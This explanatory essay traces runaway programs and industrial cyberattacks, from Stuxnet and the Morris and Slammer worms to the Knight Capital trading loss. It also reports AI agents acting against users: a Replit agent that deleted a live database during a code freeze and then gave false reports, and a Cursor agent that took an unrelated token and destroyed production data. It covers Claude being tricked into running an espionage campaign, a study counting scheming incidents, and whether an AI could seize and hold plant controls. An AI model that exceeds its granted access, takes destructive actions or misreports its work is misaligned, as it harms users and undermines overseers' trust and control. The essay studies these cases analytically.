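Nobody knows exactly how much damage Stuxnet did, but the usual estimate is that it destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* reports that one section of the plant had a major problem between November 2009 and late January 2010, which directly affected at least 11 cascades, the linked groups in which the centrifuges work. It also reports that these centrifuges often broke anyway, at rates of up to ten per cent a year. Natanz had almost 9,000 of them installed, so ordinary failures could have destroyed almost 900 in a year.

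That background may have been part of the plan. Langner thinks the attackers could have wrecked the plant outright but chose to wear it down slowly so that Iranian engineers would blame their own equipment and competence.

### Triton and the controllers that were supposed to prevent accidents

Dangerous industrial plants have a second set of controllers, called a safety instrumented system, in case the first set fails. It takes its own readings and can halt the process if conditions become unsafe, so it provides the kind of independent check that Boden's victims needed. MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) describes how attackers used a program called Triton to reach these controllers at a Saudi petrochemical refinery in August 2017.

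On the evening of 4 August, part of the Petro Rabigh complex on the Red Sea suddenly shut down. According to *The inside story of the world's most dangerous malware* (E&E News, 2019), the engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. Staff had blamed a similar shutdown in June on a mechanical fault.

Accounts of the August shutdown differ. E&E News presents it as a last-minute rescue from a gas release and a deadly explosion. Dark Reading's *US Treasury Sanctions Russian Institution Linked to Triton Malware* reports that several safety controllers detected a failure and went into a safe state, which stopped the attackers from using the program fully. The second account better explains what the engineers saw on their screens. The refinery was probably running normally, and the screens showed this accurately, but the engineers could not see that someone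 had tampered with the system that would protect them if something went wrong.

The attackers seem to have triggered the shutdown by mistake. The company lost production, but nobody was injured. The attackers' ultimate purpose is still unclear, since someone might disable a safety system either to stop a plant or to make sure a later accident kills people.

The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure* (2022) attributes the TRITON attack to a Russian state research institute. The US Treasury had already sanctioned the institute, and American prosecutors charged one of its employees, but no court has tried the case.

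### Mirai and half a million strangers' cameras

Unlike Boden and the makers of Stuxnet, who each wanted one particular plant, the people behind Mirai wanted any device they could get. Mirai, a program that appeared in August 2016, took over internet-connected equipment, mostly by trying factory passwords that the owners had never changed. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) combined seven months of measurements and found that it controlled about 600,000 devices at its peak. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* lists home routers, air-quality monitors and personal surveillance cameras among them.

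The attackers used the devices to flood chosen victims with traffic until their services failed. The victims included the large French hosting company OVH, a journalist's blog about computer crime, and Dyn, which helped direct visitors to many popular websites. Three young Americans later pleaded guilty to creating Mirai.

A camera infected by Mirai generally kept working, so its owner had little reason to suspect anything. Mirai did little harm to the owners and instead harmed people they had never heard of. But it hijacked far more machines than were hijacked at Maroochy or Natanz, and it required no knowledge of a particular plant.

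### Did anyone attack Oldsmar?

On 5 February 2021 the city of Oldsmar, Florida, told the local sheriff that an unknown person had twice gained remote access to the computer system at its water treatment plant. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office's *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (2021) gives the times as 8:00 a.m. and 1:30 p.m. Someone had raised the sodium hydroxide (lye) setting from about 100 parts per million to 11,100. An operator noticed and immediately put it back. ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021) quotes Al Braithwaite, then the city manager, who said that alarms would have caught the change if the operator had missed it. The altered water would in any case have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach the public supply.

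Two years later Braithwaite told a conference panel that the hack had never happened. According to WTSP, a local television station, he said that investigators had come to believe an employee caused the change by accident, and that the same employee corrected it within two minutes. In FOX 13 News' *'Hack' of Oldsmar water plant reported two years ago*, he attributes this finding to a four-month FBI investigation. The FBI's own statement was more cautious, saying that it had been unable to confirm that a targeted intrusion started the incident. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* concludes only that there may have been no outside hacker.

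Failing to confirm an intrusion is weaker evidence than finding that there was none, but the best-known attack on an American waterworks may have been someone's mistake with a mouse. Before that doubt emerged, the incident had prompted national warnings, and Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Oldsmar* had attributed six distinct techniques to the attacker. This suggests that analysts who assume an attack took place can identify techniques for it even if there was no attacker.

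One doubtful case matters more when there are few cases. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020) noted that no comprehensive public collection of such incidents existed. Utilities have little reason to publicize a break-in, so many real attacks have probably stayed secret.

### Water systems and supermarket fridges, 2026

In 2026 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned that attackers were changing the passwords on water utilities' controllers to lock the operators out. Some towns had to tell residents to boil their water, and some utilities had to run their equipment by hand for long periods. CISA counted more than 100 exposed systems targeted in July alone, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector* (2026) mentions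 lost pressure and flooding.

CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026) reported that more than 30 of the affected systems were in Minnesota, where investigators looked into a possible Iranian role. The United States and Iran had been at war since February. Recovery was often quick. Staff in the town of Braham noticed a malfunctioning well, isolated the system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, while residents drew on the water tower. The city of Plymouth disconnected its controllers from the cellular network and switched to manual operation, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*.

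Hackers affiliated with Iran also attempted to alter the data shown on operators' displays, according to a US advisory summarised in *Federal Agencies Update Warning on Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting PLCs* (Edwards, 2026).

The most destructive attack of the year hit French supermarkets. Overnight on 11–12 October, hackers took over the controls of commercial fridges and freezers and raised the temperature to 50°C for about six hours, according to The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). The supermarket chain Intermarché put its losses at tens of millions of euros in one day. A joint report by French intelligence and cybersecurity agencies counted 700 affected sites and at least 15 fires, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*.

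On 9 November the French government blamed Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Its agencies cited traces of Farsi, the servers the attackers used, and similarities to the unit's earlier work. The attribution is plausible but not settled. Two Russian groups had claimed responsibility for fridge attacks across Europe, and Cybernews' *France points the finger at Iran over fridge attacks* relays a journalist's report that American intelligence agencies had only "low confidence" in Iran's guilt. The dispute is over which people did it, and none of the evidence published so far suggests that a fridge controller or an AI system acted on its own.

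Damage elsewhere was usually smaller. On 18 November, Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) covered written testimony in which the US homeland security secretary said that Iranian attacks on industrial sites had historically been localised and caused minimal damage, but that poor protection could still lead to devastating consequences. A minister confirmed that a small British power generator also suffered a cyber incident in July. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) reports claims from unnamed press sources that the generator was offline for four days and that Iranians were responsible.

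### Attackers who use AI

Meanwhile, attackers had begun to give AI much of the work. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, detected suspicious activity and traced it to a spying operation. It disclosed the operation that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), blaming a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had posed to Claude as a security firm running defensive tests, then used it against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, puts Claude's share of the operation at 80 to 90%.

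Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's full report says Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented its results, so the attackers had to check its work. The percentage is Anthropic's own estimate, which outsiders cannot verify.

People chose the targets and approved the main steps, so the break-ins were hijackings of the victims' computers. Claude's role is harder to classify. It followed the attackers' directions, so in that sense it never turned on its operators. It did break the rules of Anthropic, its owner, but only after the attackers lied to it about the job. The campaign is good evidence that an AI agent can carry out most of an intrusion once someone gives it a goal, but it doesn't show what such an agent would do without one.

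The spies were after information, but other attackers have used AI to target industrial equipment. On 19 August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write tools against a common family of Siemens controllers. They said this reduces the skill and time an attack takes, according to MeriTalk's *Feds Warn of Active Cyber Threat Targeting Siemens Devices*. The agencies did not say who the attackers were, as SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* notes.

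### Could an AI agent use the same routes?

Hijackings prove that a stranger can take control of a machine through a network, sometimes without the owner noticing, but they do not show that a machine would take control for itself. The Maroochy pumps failed because Boden interfered with them after he didn't get another job.

Someone who worries about AI can fairly object that a controller that accepts Boden's commands would accept the same commands from a program, because it checks the form of a message and perhaps a password, but not whether a human sent it. On this view, past cases have already shown that control systems can be turned on their owners, and an AI would only be a new kind of attacker.

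The reply is convincing for badly protected equipment. Security experts told Reuters that the French fridge attack looked easy, and the manufacturer of many of the units said several were obsolete or ran outdated software. An agent that could do most of the work of a spying campaign would probably have little difficulty breaking into a supermarket's freezer controls.

Complex plants are harder to attack. The makers of Stuxnet needed detailed knowledge of Natanz and reportedly rehearsed on centrifuges of the same type. The Triton attackers, apparently backed by a state institute, still tripped the safety system by accident. An agent might learn a good deal from stolen documents, but it would also need to predict how particular valves and pipes would behave, with few chances to practise before somebody noticed. More capable agents may well overcome these difficulties, though no attack described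 here shows an agent doing so.

Keeping control is harder still, because the owners can usually reach the machine. Plymouth's staff cut the connection and ran their pumps by hand, and an intruder on the network can do little to stop someone working a valve by hand. Some controllers also have a physical switch that blocks remote changes to their program, and in July 2026 the FBI and its partner agencies advised owners of one make to use it. A town can run a few pumps manually for a week, but an attack on hundreds of sites at once could exhaust the people who know how. Staff who believe false readings on their screens also won't try to take manual control.

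So the reply shows that an AI agent could have the means to disrupt a plant, at least a poorly defended one, but not that it could keep control of the plant. It also doesn't show whether an agent would have a motive to try. A person supplied the objective in every confirmed hijacking here, so evidence that an AI system would adopt such an objective unprompted has to come from cases without a human attacker.

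## Can networked programs run away from the people who started them?

Networked programs can run away from the people who started them, and in four well-documented cases they did, for between 45 minutes and about two days. Three of the programs were worms, which copy themselves from one computer to another over a network, and the fourth traded shares. The people who released two of the worms put them on strangers' computers but, unlike the makers of Mirai, did not control them once they were running.

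### The worm at Xerox

Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, had more than 100 computers on one network, and many were idle at night. In *The "Worm" Programs*, Shoch and Hupp (1982) describe how they used the idle machines to run a worm, a program made up of segments that each ran on a different computer. To add a segment, an existing one queried machines in turn until it found an idle one, then had that machine restart over the network and load a copy of the worm. The segments regularly exchanged status messages, and if one stopped sending them, the others replaced it.

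A worm could run on a machine only if the machine accepted a request to restart, and the user could reclaim the machine at any time. The researchers had also left out the code for writing to disk, so that a worm could not damage anyone's files.

Some of Shoch and Hupp's worms did useful work, such as placing wake-up calls by telephone or computing the frames of an animation. The one that went wrong was a test that did nothing except keep itself running. They left it on a small number of machines one night and came back to find dozens of computers crashed. If anyone restarted the usual idle program on one of them, the worm loaded itself onto the machine and crashed it again.

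They suspect that a copy of the program became corrupted as it moved between machines. The damaged copy could still recruit a computer but could not start properly there. The worm therefore never reached its full size and kept looking for more machines.

Nobody knew which computers still held a working segment, and some were in locked rooms. The researchers had vaguely worried about something like this and had built in a way to stop the program. They used a separate control program to send a message over the network telling every segment to stop, whatever it was doing. They all stopped, leaving about 100 crashed computers around the building for people to restart by hand.

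Shoch and Hupp also found that a worm could outgrow its limit without any corruption. Suppose the link between a worm's two segments is cut for a while. Each segment stops receiving messages from the other and starts a new segment to replace it, so there are two worms when the link is restored. To catch such growth, Shoch and Hupp wrote a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network and could shrink or shut down any worm that passed a set size. After the test period, their worms ran without trouble until someone stopped them, and one ran for more than a month.

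### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet. According to the appeal judgment in his criminal case, *United States v. Morris* (Second Circuit, 1991), he wanted to demonstrate the weaknesses of network security by exploiting flaws he had discovered. The code is at least consistent with that aim. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, analyzed the worm at MIT and found nothing in it that would destroy data. They did find several disguises, including running under the name of an ordinary system program.

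Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without slowing computers by piling up on them, so he programmed it to check whether a machine already had a copy before copying itself there. But he feared that administrators would protect their computers by making them falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that response.

Robert Morris had badly underestimated how often his worm would check whether a machine was already infected. An infected machine that was checked 70 times would acquire about ten extra copies. Each copy then searched for other machines to infect, so the checks became more frequent. Eichin and Rochlis found further faults in the check. Copies that arrived at the same moment could fail to detect each other, and a copy that was set to quit went through a long round of password guessing before it did.

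Administrators could see the effect within minutes. At the University of Utah, one killed the copies on an overloaded computer at 10:20 that evening. By 10:41 new copies had pushed the computer's load to more than ten times the normal level, and he soon shut it down.

When Morris realised what was happening, he called a friend at Harvard, and they sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm. The network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help. Many sites had meanwhile switched off their email because the worm was using it to spread. This delayed some important messages by up to 20 hours and did not keep those sites safe, since the worm had other ways in.

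University programmers worked out how the worm operated, and they circulated repairs. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a review by the US Congress's auditors, says the programmers had eradicated the worm at most sites within two days. A court sentenced Morris to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers, but GAO gave this as a maximum, writing "up to 6,000". The figure is also exactly a tenth of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet, itself a round estimate, so somebody probably guessed a percentage. Counting the infected computers would have been difficult because the worm hid itself and disappeared when a computer was shut down. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford says only that it reached "thousands of machines", and the evidence doesn't support a more precise figure.

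Estimates of the cost varied even more. Virus Bulletin, a trade journal, reported in 1990 that an industry association had put the damage at $96 million, a figure that Cornell's inquiry dismissed as grossly exaggerated. Most informed observers preferred Spafford's figure of $200,000.

### How fast can copies multiply?

If each copy of a program makes new copies at a steady rate, their number doubles at regular intervals. The number of copies after a time *t* is

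N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

where N₀ is the number at the start and T is the time it takes to double. One copy that doubles every minute becomes two after a minute, four after two minutes and 1,024 after ten. An administrator who checks after five minutes finds only 32, which looks manageable.

Slammer, also called Sapphire, was the fastest worm of its time. It began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had released a fix for six months earlier. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, give or take a second. They recorded 74,856 infected addresses in half an hour, and the true total was certainly higher.

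Going from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16.2 doublings, or 138 seconds at 8.5 seconds each. The margin of error in the doubling time gives a range of about 121 to 154 seconds.

Slammer took longer. Researchers found that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, most of them in the first few minutes.

One is that the worm ran out of targets. Slammer chose addresses at random, so as it spread, more and more of its attempts landed on machines that it had already infected. With K vulnerable machines in total, the formula becomes

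N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N₀)/N₀) × 2^(−t/T))

This is the logistic curve, which starts out like simple doubling and flattens as N approaches K. Before Slammer appeared, *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) used this kind of analysis to predict that very fast worms were possible. With K at 75,000 and the same doubling time, the curve shows only half the machines infected at 138 seconds, when simple doubling would have infected them all. It reaches 90% at about 165 seconds, so running out of targets explains a delay of less than half a minute.

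The rest probably comes from congestion. The doubling time of 8.5 seconds applied to the first minute, when one infected machine would have become only about 130. As the worm spread, its copies competed for the same internet connections, and some networks failed under the load. After about three minutes the worm was sending more than 55 million probes a second, and growth slowed because many networks could carry no more. Both formulas assume that T is constant, which was no longer true.

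Slammer spread quickly at first because it was simple. In a longer article, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), the same researchers explain that the whole program was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet, the unit in which networks carry data. An infected machine could therefore send out copies without waiting for replies, at an average of about 4,000 a second. The internet had some 4.3 billion possible addresses, so with 75,000 vulnerable machines, about one copy in 57,000 would reach one. Each infected machine would then infect another roughly every 14 seconds, and the number of infections would double about every ten seconds. That is close to the estimate, and a larger vulnerable population would bring it closer.

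Code Red, a 2001 worm, had to wait for an answer from each address it tried, and the number of infected machines doubled about every 37 minutes. At that rate, the 16.2 doublings take ten hours, which gives administrators time to respond. Slammer spread too fast for that. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, which relieved their networks but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected nearly every machine it could.

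### Slammer at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant

The Slammer worm carried no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines. It also disabled two monitoring systems at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio.

The company that ran the plant had a firewall, a filter on incoming traffic, that would have blocked the worm. But the worm came from a consultant's infected server, over a direct line into the corporate network that bypassed the firewall. The US nuclear regulator says it had warned plants about such connections the year before (NRC, 2003). The company's information technology staff dealt with the warning but did not tell the engineers responsible for the plant's computers, who also did not know about Microsoft's repair.

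The plant's network slowed during the morning. By 4:50 p.m., more than 16 hours after Slammer's release, the operators had lost the safety parameter display, which brings the plant's critical readings together. It stayed off for 4 hours and 50 minutes. The plant process computer, another monitoring system, failed by 5:13 p.m. and was unavailable for just over six hours. Slammer existed only in memory, so staff removed it by shutting down the infected server, and then installed the patch.

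The regulator did not consider the event significant, because the systems that controlled and protected the reactor kept working. The reactor had also been shut down since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the steel cap of its vessel. According to Information Security News, an older, analogue backup for the display was unaffected. But CBS News reported that operators used the two lost systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents. They would have had less information than usual if an accident had happened that evening.

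Slammer sent so much traffic that the plant's computers could not communicate with each other. It contained nothing about nuclear plants and did not forge any readings, so the operators, unlike those at Natanz, at least knew that their information was missing.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A program can run away from its operators without copying itself. Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software made unwanted trades for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US stock market regulator's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) traces the loss to a software update.

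Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained Power Peg, an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight began replacing Power Peg with new code that used the same switch. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer counted the shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not send this information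 to the router.

The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10%.

From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and people generally did not read them. Senior staff noticed the unusual holdings when the market opened. The tool they used to monitor risk gave no automatic warning, did not show the limits it was supposed to help enforce, fell behind when trading was heavy, and could not stop orders.

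Knight's engineers tried to find the problem while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Knight eventually stopped the orders. The SEC (2013) later announced a $12 million settlement with the firm.

The loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the software ran. Because nothing was doubling, stopping it in half the time would have saved about half the money. Delay matters differently with a worm, because the number of infected machines doubles repeatedly at first. If administrators everywhere had blocked Slammer after one minute, they would have saved almost all the vulnerable machines, but blocking it after ten minutes would have saved very few.

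### Why nobody stopped them sooner

Each of these programs kept repeating one step because the condition that should have stopped it was missing, weakened or never met. The Xerox worm would have stopped recruiting machines once it had enough working segments, but the corrupted copy could not produce any. Knight's router no longer had a working count of completed trades. Morris deliberately weakened the rule that would have limited his worm to one copy per machine, and Slammer had no limit.

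The repetition was also too fast for people to understand the fault before it had done most of its damage, which is the situation Norbert Wiener feared. Knight could have disconnected its router from the market at any moment, but its staff did not know which system was at fault, and the firm had given them no guidance on when to disconnect one. The regulator concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the episode.

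In some cases the attempt to stop the program relied on something the program had already disrupted. Morris had to send his instructions over the network his worm was clogging, and administrators who had turned off their email couldn't receive the repair that way. At Xerox, by contrast, the stop message worked at once because the researchers had built the response to it into every copy before launching any. They could also use it without knowing what had gone wrong.

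A stranger who writes a worm has no reason to include a way to stop it, so Moore and his colleagues argued that defences against fast worms have to be automatic. Slammer was unusually easy to block because few other programs needed the channel it used. If it had used the same channel as ordinary web traffic, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm.

### Did the programs defeat their operators?

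In a narrow sense, networked programs have run away from the people who started them. The Slammer worm contained about as much information as a short paragraph of text, yet it spread through networks run by trained professionals before any of them could react. This is persuasive evidence that a program doesn't have to be clever to outpace people.

Morris, the two researchers at Xerox and the staff of Knight lost control of programs they had started themselves. The people who ran the infected computers in 1988 and 2003 were instead victims of a stranger who had hijacked their machines. Nobody has identified Slammer's author, so we cannot say whether the worm did anything its author did not want.

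The worms also come fairly close to having an objective. When a user took back a computer from the Xerox worm, the worm found another, which meets the test of trying a second route when somebody blocks the first. But its objective was to keep a set number of segments running, and it stopped when the researchers sent it the command to stop.

Morris's worm is a harder case because it had four ways of breaking into a computer and was built to resist removal. But Morris had thought of each trick in advance, and the worm could not look for new holes when programmers closed the ones it used. His precaution against false answers led to repeated infections, which Eichin and Rochlis considered critical to the worm's failure because they overloaded computers and drew attention to it.

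Slammer kept sending copies long after almost nothing was left to infect, which slowed its growth and made it easy to detect. Moore and his colleagues pointed out that a more sophisticated worm might have stopped at that point and lain dormant on more than 75,000 machines, many of which nobody would have identified. A program trying to keep control of those machines would have had good reason to do the same.

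## How often do AI agents in everyday use act against their users?

AI agents regularly act against their users, but nobody knows how often. In July 2026 people reported more than 300 cases on one social network alone. Most did little damage, and in many the agent may have misunderstood its instructions. The cases in which an agent ran into a limit and found its own way around it matter most as precedents, because the worms of 1988 and 2003 could use only the tricks their programmers had planned.

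### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was "vibe coding" with an AI agent from the company Replit, which means he told the agent in plain words what to build and left it to write the code. On 18 July he wrote on X that the agent had deleted his production (live) database. He had told it to observe a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the code. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reports that the database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. It also reproduces a post in which Lemkin complained that Replit had been "constantly ignoring code freezes" even before the deletion.

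According to SFist (2025), Lemkin said the agent then fabricated reports and user data and claimed that recovery was impossible. The blogger Jack Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got his data back. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's own introductory guide described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes.

### PocketOS, April 2026

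PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how an agent deleted those records in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for tests, when it found that some login credentials did not match, and it tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume.

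To do that, it needed a token, a string of characters that works as a key, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and did not know that it could also delete live data. The hosting company, Railway, did not ask for confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the database, so a single command destroyed both. The newest backup stored elsewhere was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, firms had no record of the customers who came to collect cars.

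Crane's account puts the deletion on 24 April. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but that Friday was the 24th. PocketOS eventually recovered the data, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*.

### What an agent's confession is worth

When users demanded explanations, Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" and called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment". The PocketOS agent listed the principles it had violated, and Crane called the list a confession.

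Such statements are poor evidence of motive. A language model composes them afterwards from the text of the conversation, including the question, and has no record of its reasons unless it wrote them down at the time. The wording of the question can also influence the answer. Tom's Hardware quotes Lemkin as asking, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?", which invites an apology more than an explanation. The Replit agent was also wrong about the rollback, so its unverifiable report of panic deserves little trust.

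Another weakness of the PocketOS confession is that the rule it quotes forbids destructive commands in git, the program that coders use to track versions of their work. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the agent confessed to breaking a rule that did not strictly cover what it had done. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. That would make the loss of the live data a mistake, unless the statement is false, in which case the rest of the confession is no more reliable.

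The commands an agent issued are better evidence. At PocketOS, the agent lacked a token it needed, searched elsewhere and used one that Crane had made for another purpose. This looks like unauthorised goal pursuit, though the goal was only to get a test system working. Destroying the customers' records was a malfunction, since it did nothing for that goal and would not have happened if Railway had limited what each token could do. Crane mostly blamed Cursor and Railway.

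The Replit case is harder to classify. The agent plainly broke an instruction, but the published accounts do not show what the deletion was supposed to achieve.

### 698 incidents in five months

Two stories cannot show how common such behaviour is. To find more, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched X for screenshots and shared conversations in which AI systems appeared to misbehave (*Scheming in the wild*, 2026). The three work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, and the British government's AI Security Institute funded the project.

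They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, which means that the system pursues something its developer or user did not intend and hides this from human oversight. But they counted a wider group of "scheming-related" behaviours, which had to meet only one half of the definition. An agent that openly disobeys therefore counts, and one that lies about its work may count too.

They reached their total in four steps:

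1. A search collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation.
2. A cheap language model discarded 94.6% of them, under instructions to keep anything doubtful. This left 183,420. The paper's abstract calls these transcripts, but they are really candidates, which the authors say "may or may not be credible".
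3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each candidate from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence, and 895 scored at least 5. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot that looks more like misalignment or concealment than like an ordinary error. The evidence can still be partial, the behaviour minor or the post's credibility open to some doubt.
4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

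Of the 698 cases, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8, and none scored 9. The researchers found no catastrophic cases and describe most of the harm as limited or easy to reverse.

Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening grew 1.7-fold, and the number expressing any negative reaction to AI grew 1.3-fold. A general increase in complaints about AI therefore doesn't fully explain the rise.

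The reliability of the total depends on the model that did the scoring. Shaffer Shane and his colleagues tested nine models on 52 posts that two people had also scored. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, Claude's agreement with the human consensus was 0.77, while the two people's agreement with each other was 0.70. That is a good result, but 52 posts are too few to reveal a rare error. Even if Claude wrongly passed only one irrelevant post in 500, those posts would account for about 365 of the 895.

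The study also failed to merge some likely duplicates. Its appendix lists five posts about Replit as separate incidents, though two of them seem to describe the same event, the deletion of Lemkin's database. A few duplicates hardly change a total of 698. But Lemkin lost his database in July 2025, three months before the study's period began, so some incidents in the monthly figures happened well before the posts that reported them.

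### Was July 2026 a record?

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs a continuing count of incidents, the Loss of Control Observatory. It recorded more than 300 in July 2026, almost double the June number, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The rate was 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, a figure Hindustan Times was still quoting in November. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) puts the total for 2026 at more than 1,600 by late summer.

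The doubling is less dramatic when compared with the earlier peak of 10.5 incidents a day in March. If July's count was almost twice June's, June had only about five a day. Reports must therefore have fallen by roughly half during the spring and then recovered, rather than climbing steadily. The August record was about 8% above the March peak.

The Observatory's name can also mislead, because the Observatory counts a case as loss of control if there is clear evidence suggesting scheming or related behaviour. An assistant that invents test results can qualify even if its user could have switched it off at any moment. The UN scientific panel's definition is much stricter.

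Other counts differ greatly. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news stories, added 148 incidents of every kind between May and July. The OECD's monitor, which classifies news reports automatically, lists the Observatory's whole July count as a single incident, under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

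### Why the counts are not rates

We can't say how likely an AI agent is to act against its user. We would have to divide the number of incidents by the number of tasks people gave to agents, and nobody has published the number of tasks.

Suppose that people give agents a million tasks in one month, and that 100 of these lead to an incident that somebody posts about. That is one in 10,000. A few months later people give agents four million tasks and post about 200 incidents. The count has doubled, but the risk per task has halved, to one in 20,000. In general,

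reported incidents = tasks × risk per task × share of incidents that users report

and a rise in the count could come from any of the three.

Growth in use is a plausible explanation for the 4.9-fold rise. OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal AI agents, came out in November 2025, after the study's period had begun, so its use grew from nothing. It was involved in both the highest-scoring incident and the most widely shared one, in which an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user told it to stop. The study traced 112 posts to that one event, and a story shared that widely probably encourages other people to post their own.

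The comparison with general complaints about AI does not show whether the risk per task rose, because most people who complain about AI are not running agents. If people reported the same share of incidents throughout, the risk per task fell if the use of agents grew more than fivefold, but more than doubled if use only doubled.

Some evidence suggests that increased use is not the only reason for the rise in cases. The share of cases with more serious consequences has also grown, according to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Increased use at the same risk would increase the number of serious cases, but would not by itself raise their share. However, users may have given their agents access to more valuable things, so the same mistake would do more damage.

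The reports also come from one platform, and most of this year's came from software developers. Developers give agents access to files, passwords and databases, so they have more opportunities to see one misbehave than someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe. Few reports involve agents in hospitals, schools or government offices, and employees in any field may have to keep an incident confidential.

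For these reasons the researchers think the true number is almost certainly higher than their count. They are very likely right, but that doesn't tell us the risk per task. Calculating it requires the total number of tasks, which the companies that run the models could get from their usage records. A more awkward problem is that users can post only about what they notice, so the count would miss any agent that hid its actions successfully and overrepresent clumsy concealment. The Observatory wants the companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents.

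### Mistakes or goal pursuit?

Shaffer Shane and his colleagues did not divide their 698 incidents into mistakes and goal pursuit, and they say that scheming is difficult to prove in any individual case. An agent that deletes the wrong files may be pursuing its own aim, or it may have misread the request or lost track of an earlier instruction.

Their scores give a rough idea, because a score of 7 or above requires behaviour that is clearly not an ordinary error. Only 30 incidents, or about 4%, scored that high. The other 96% may or may not have been ordinary errors. Some of the 30 may not involve goal pursuit, because an incident could also score 7 for notable concealment.

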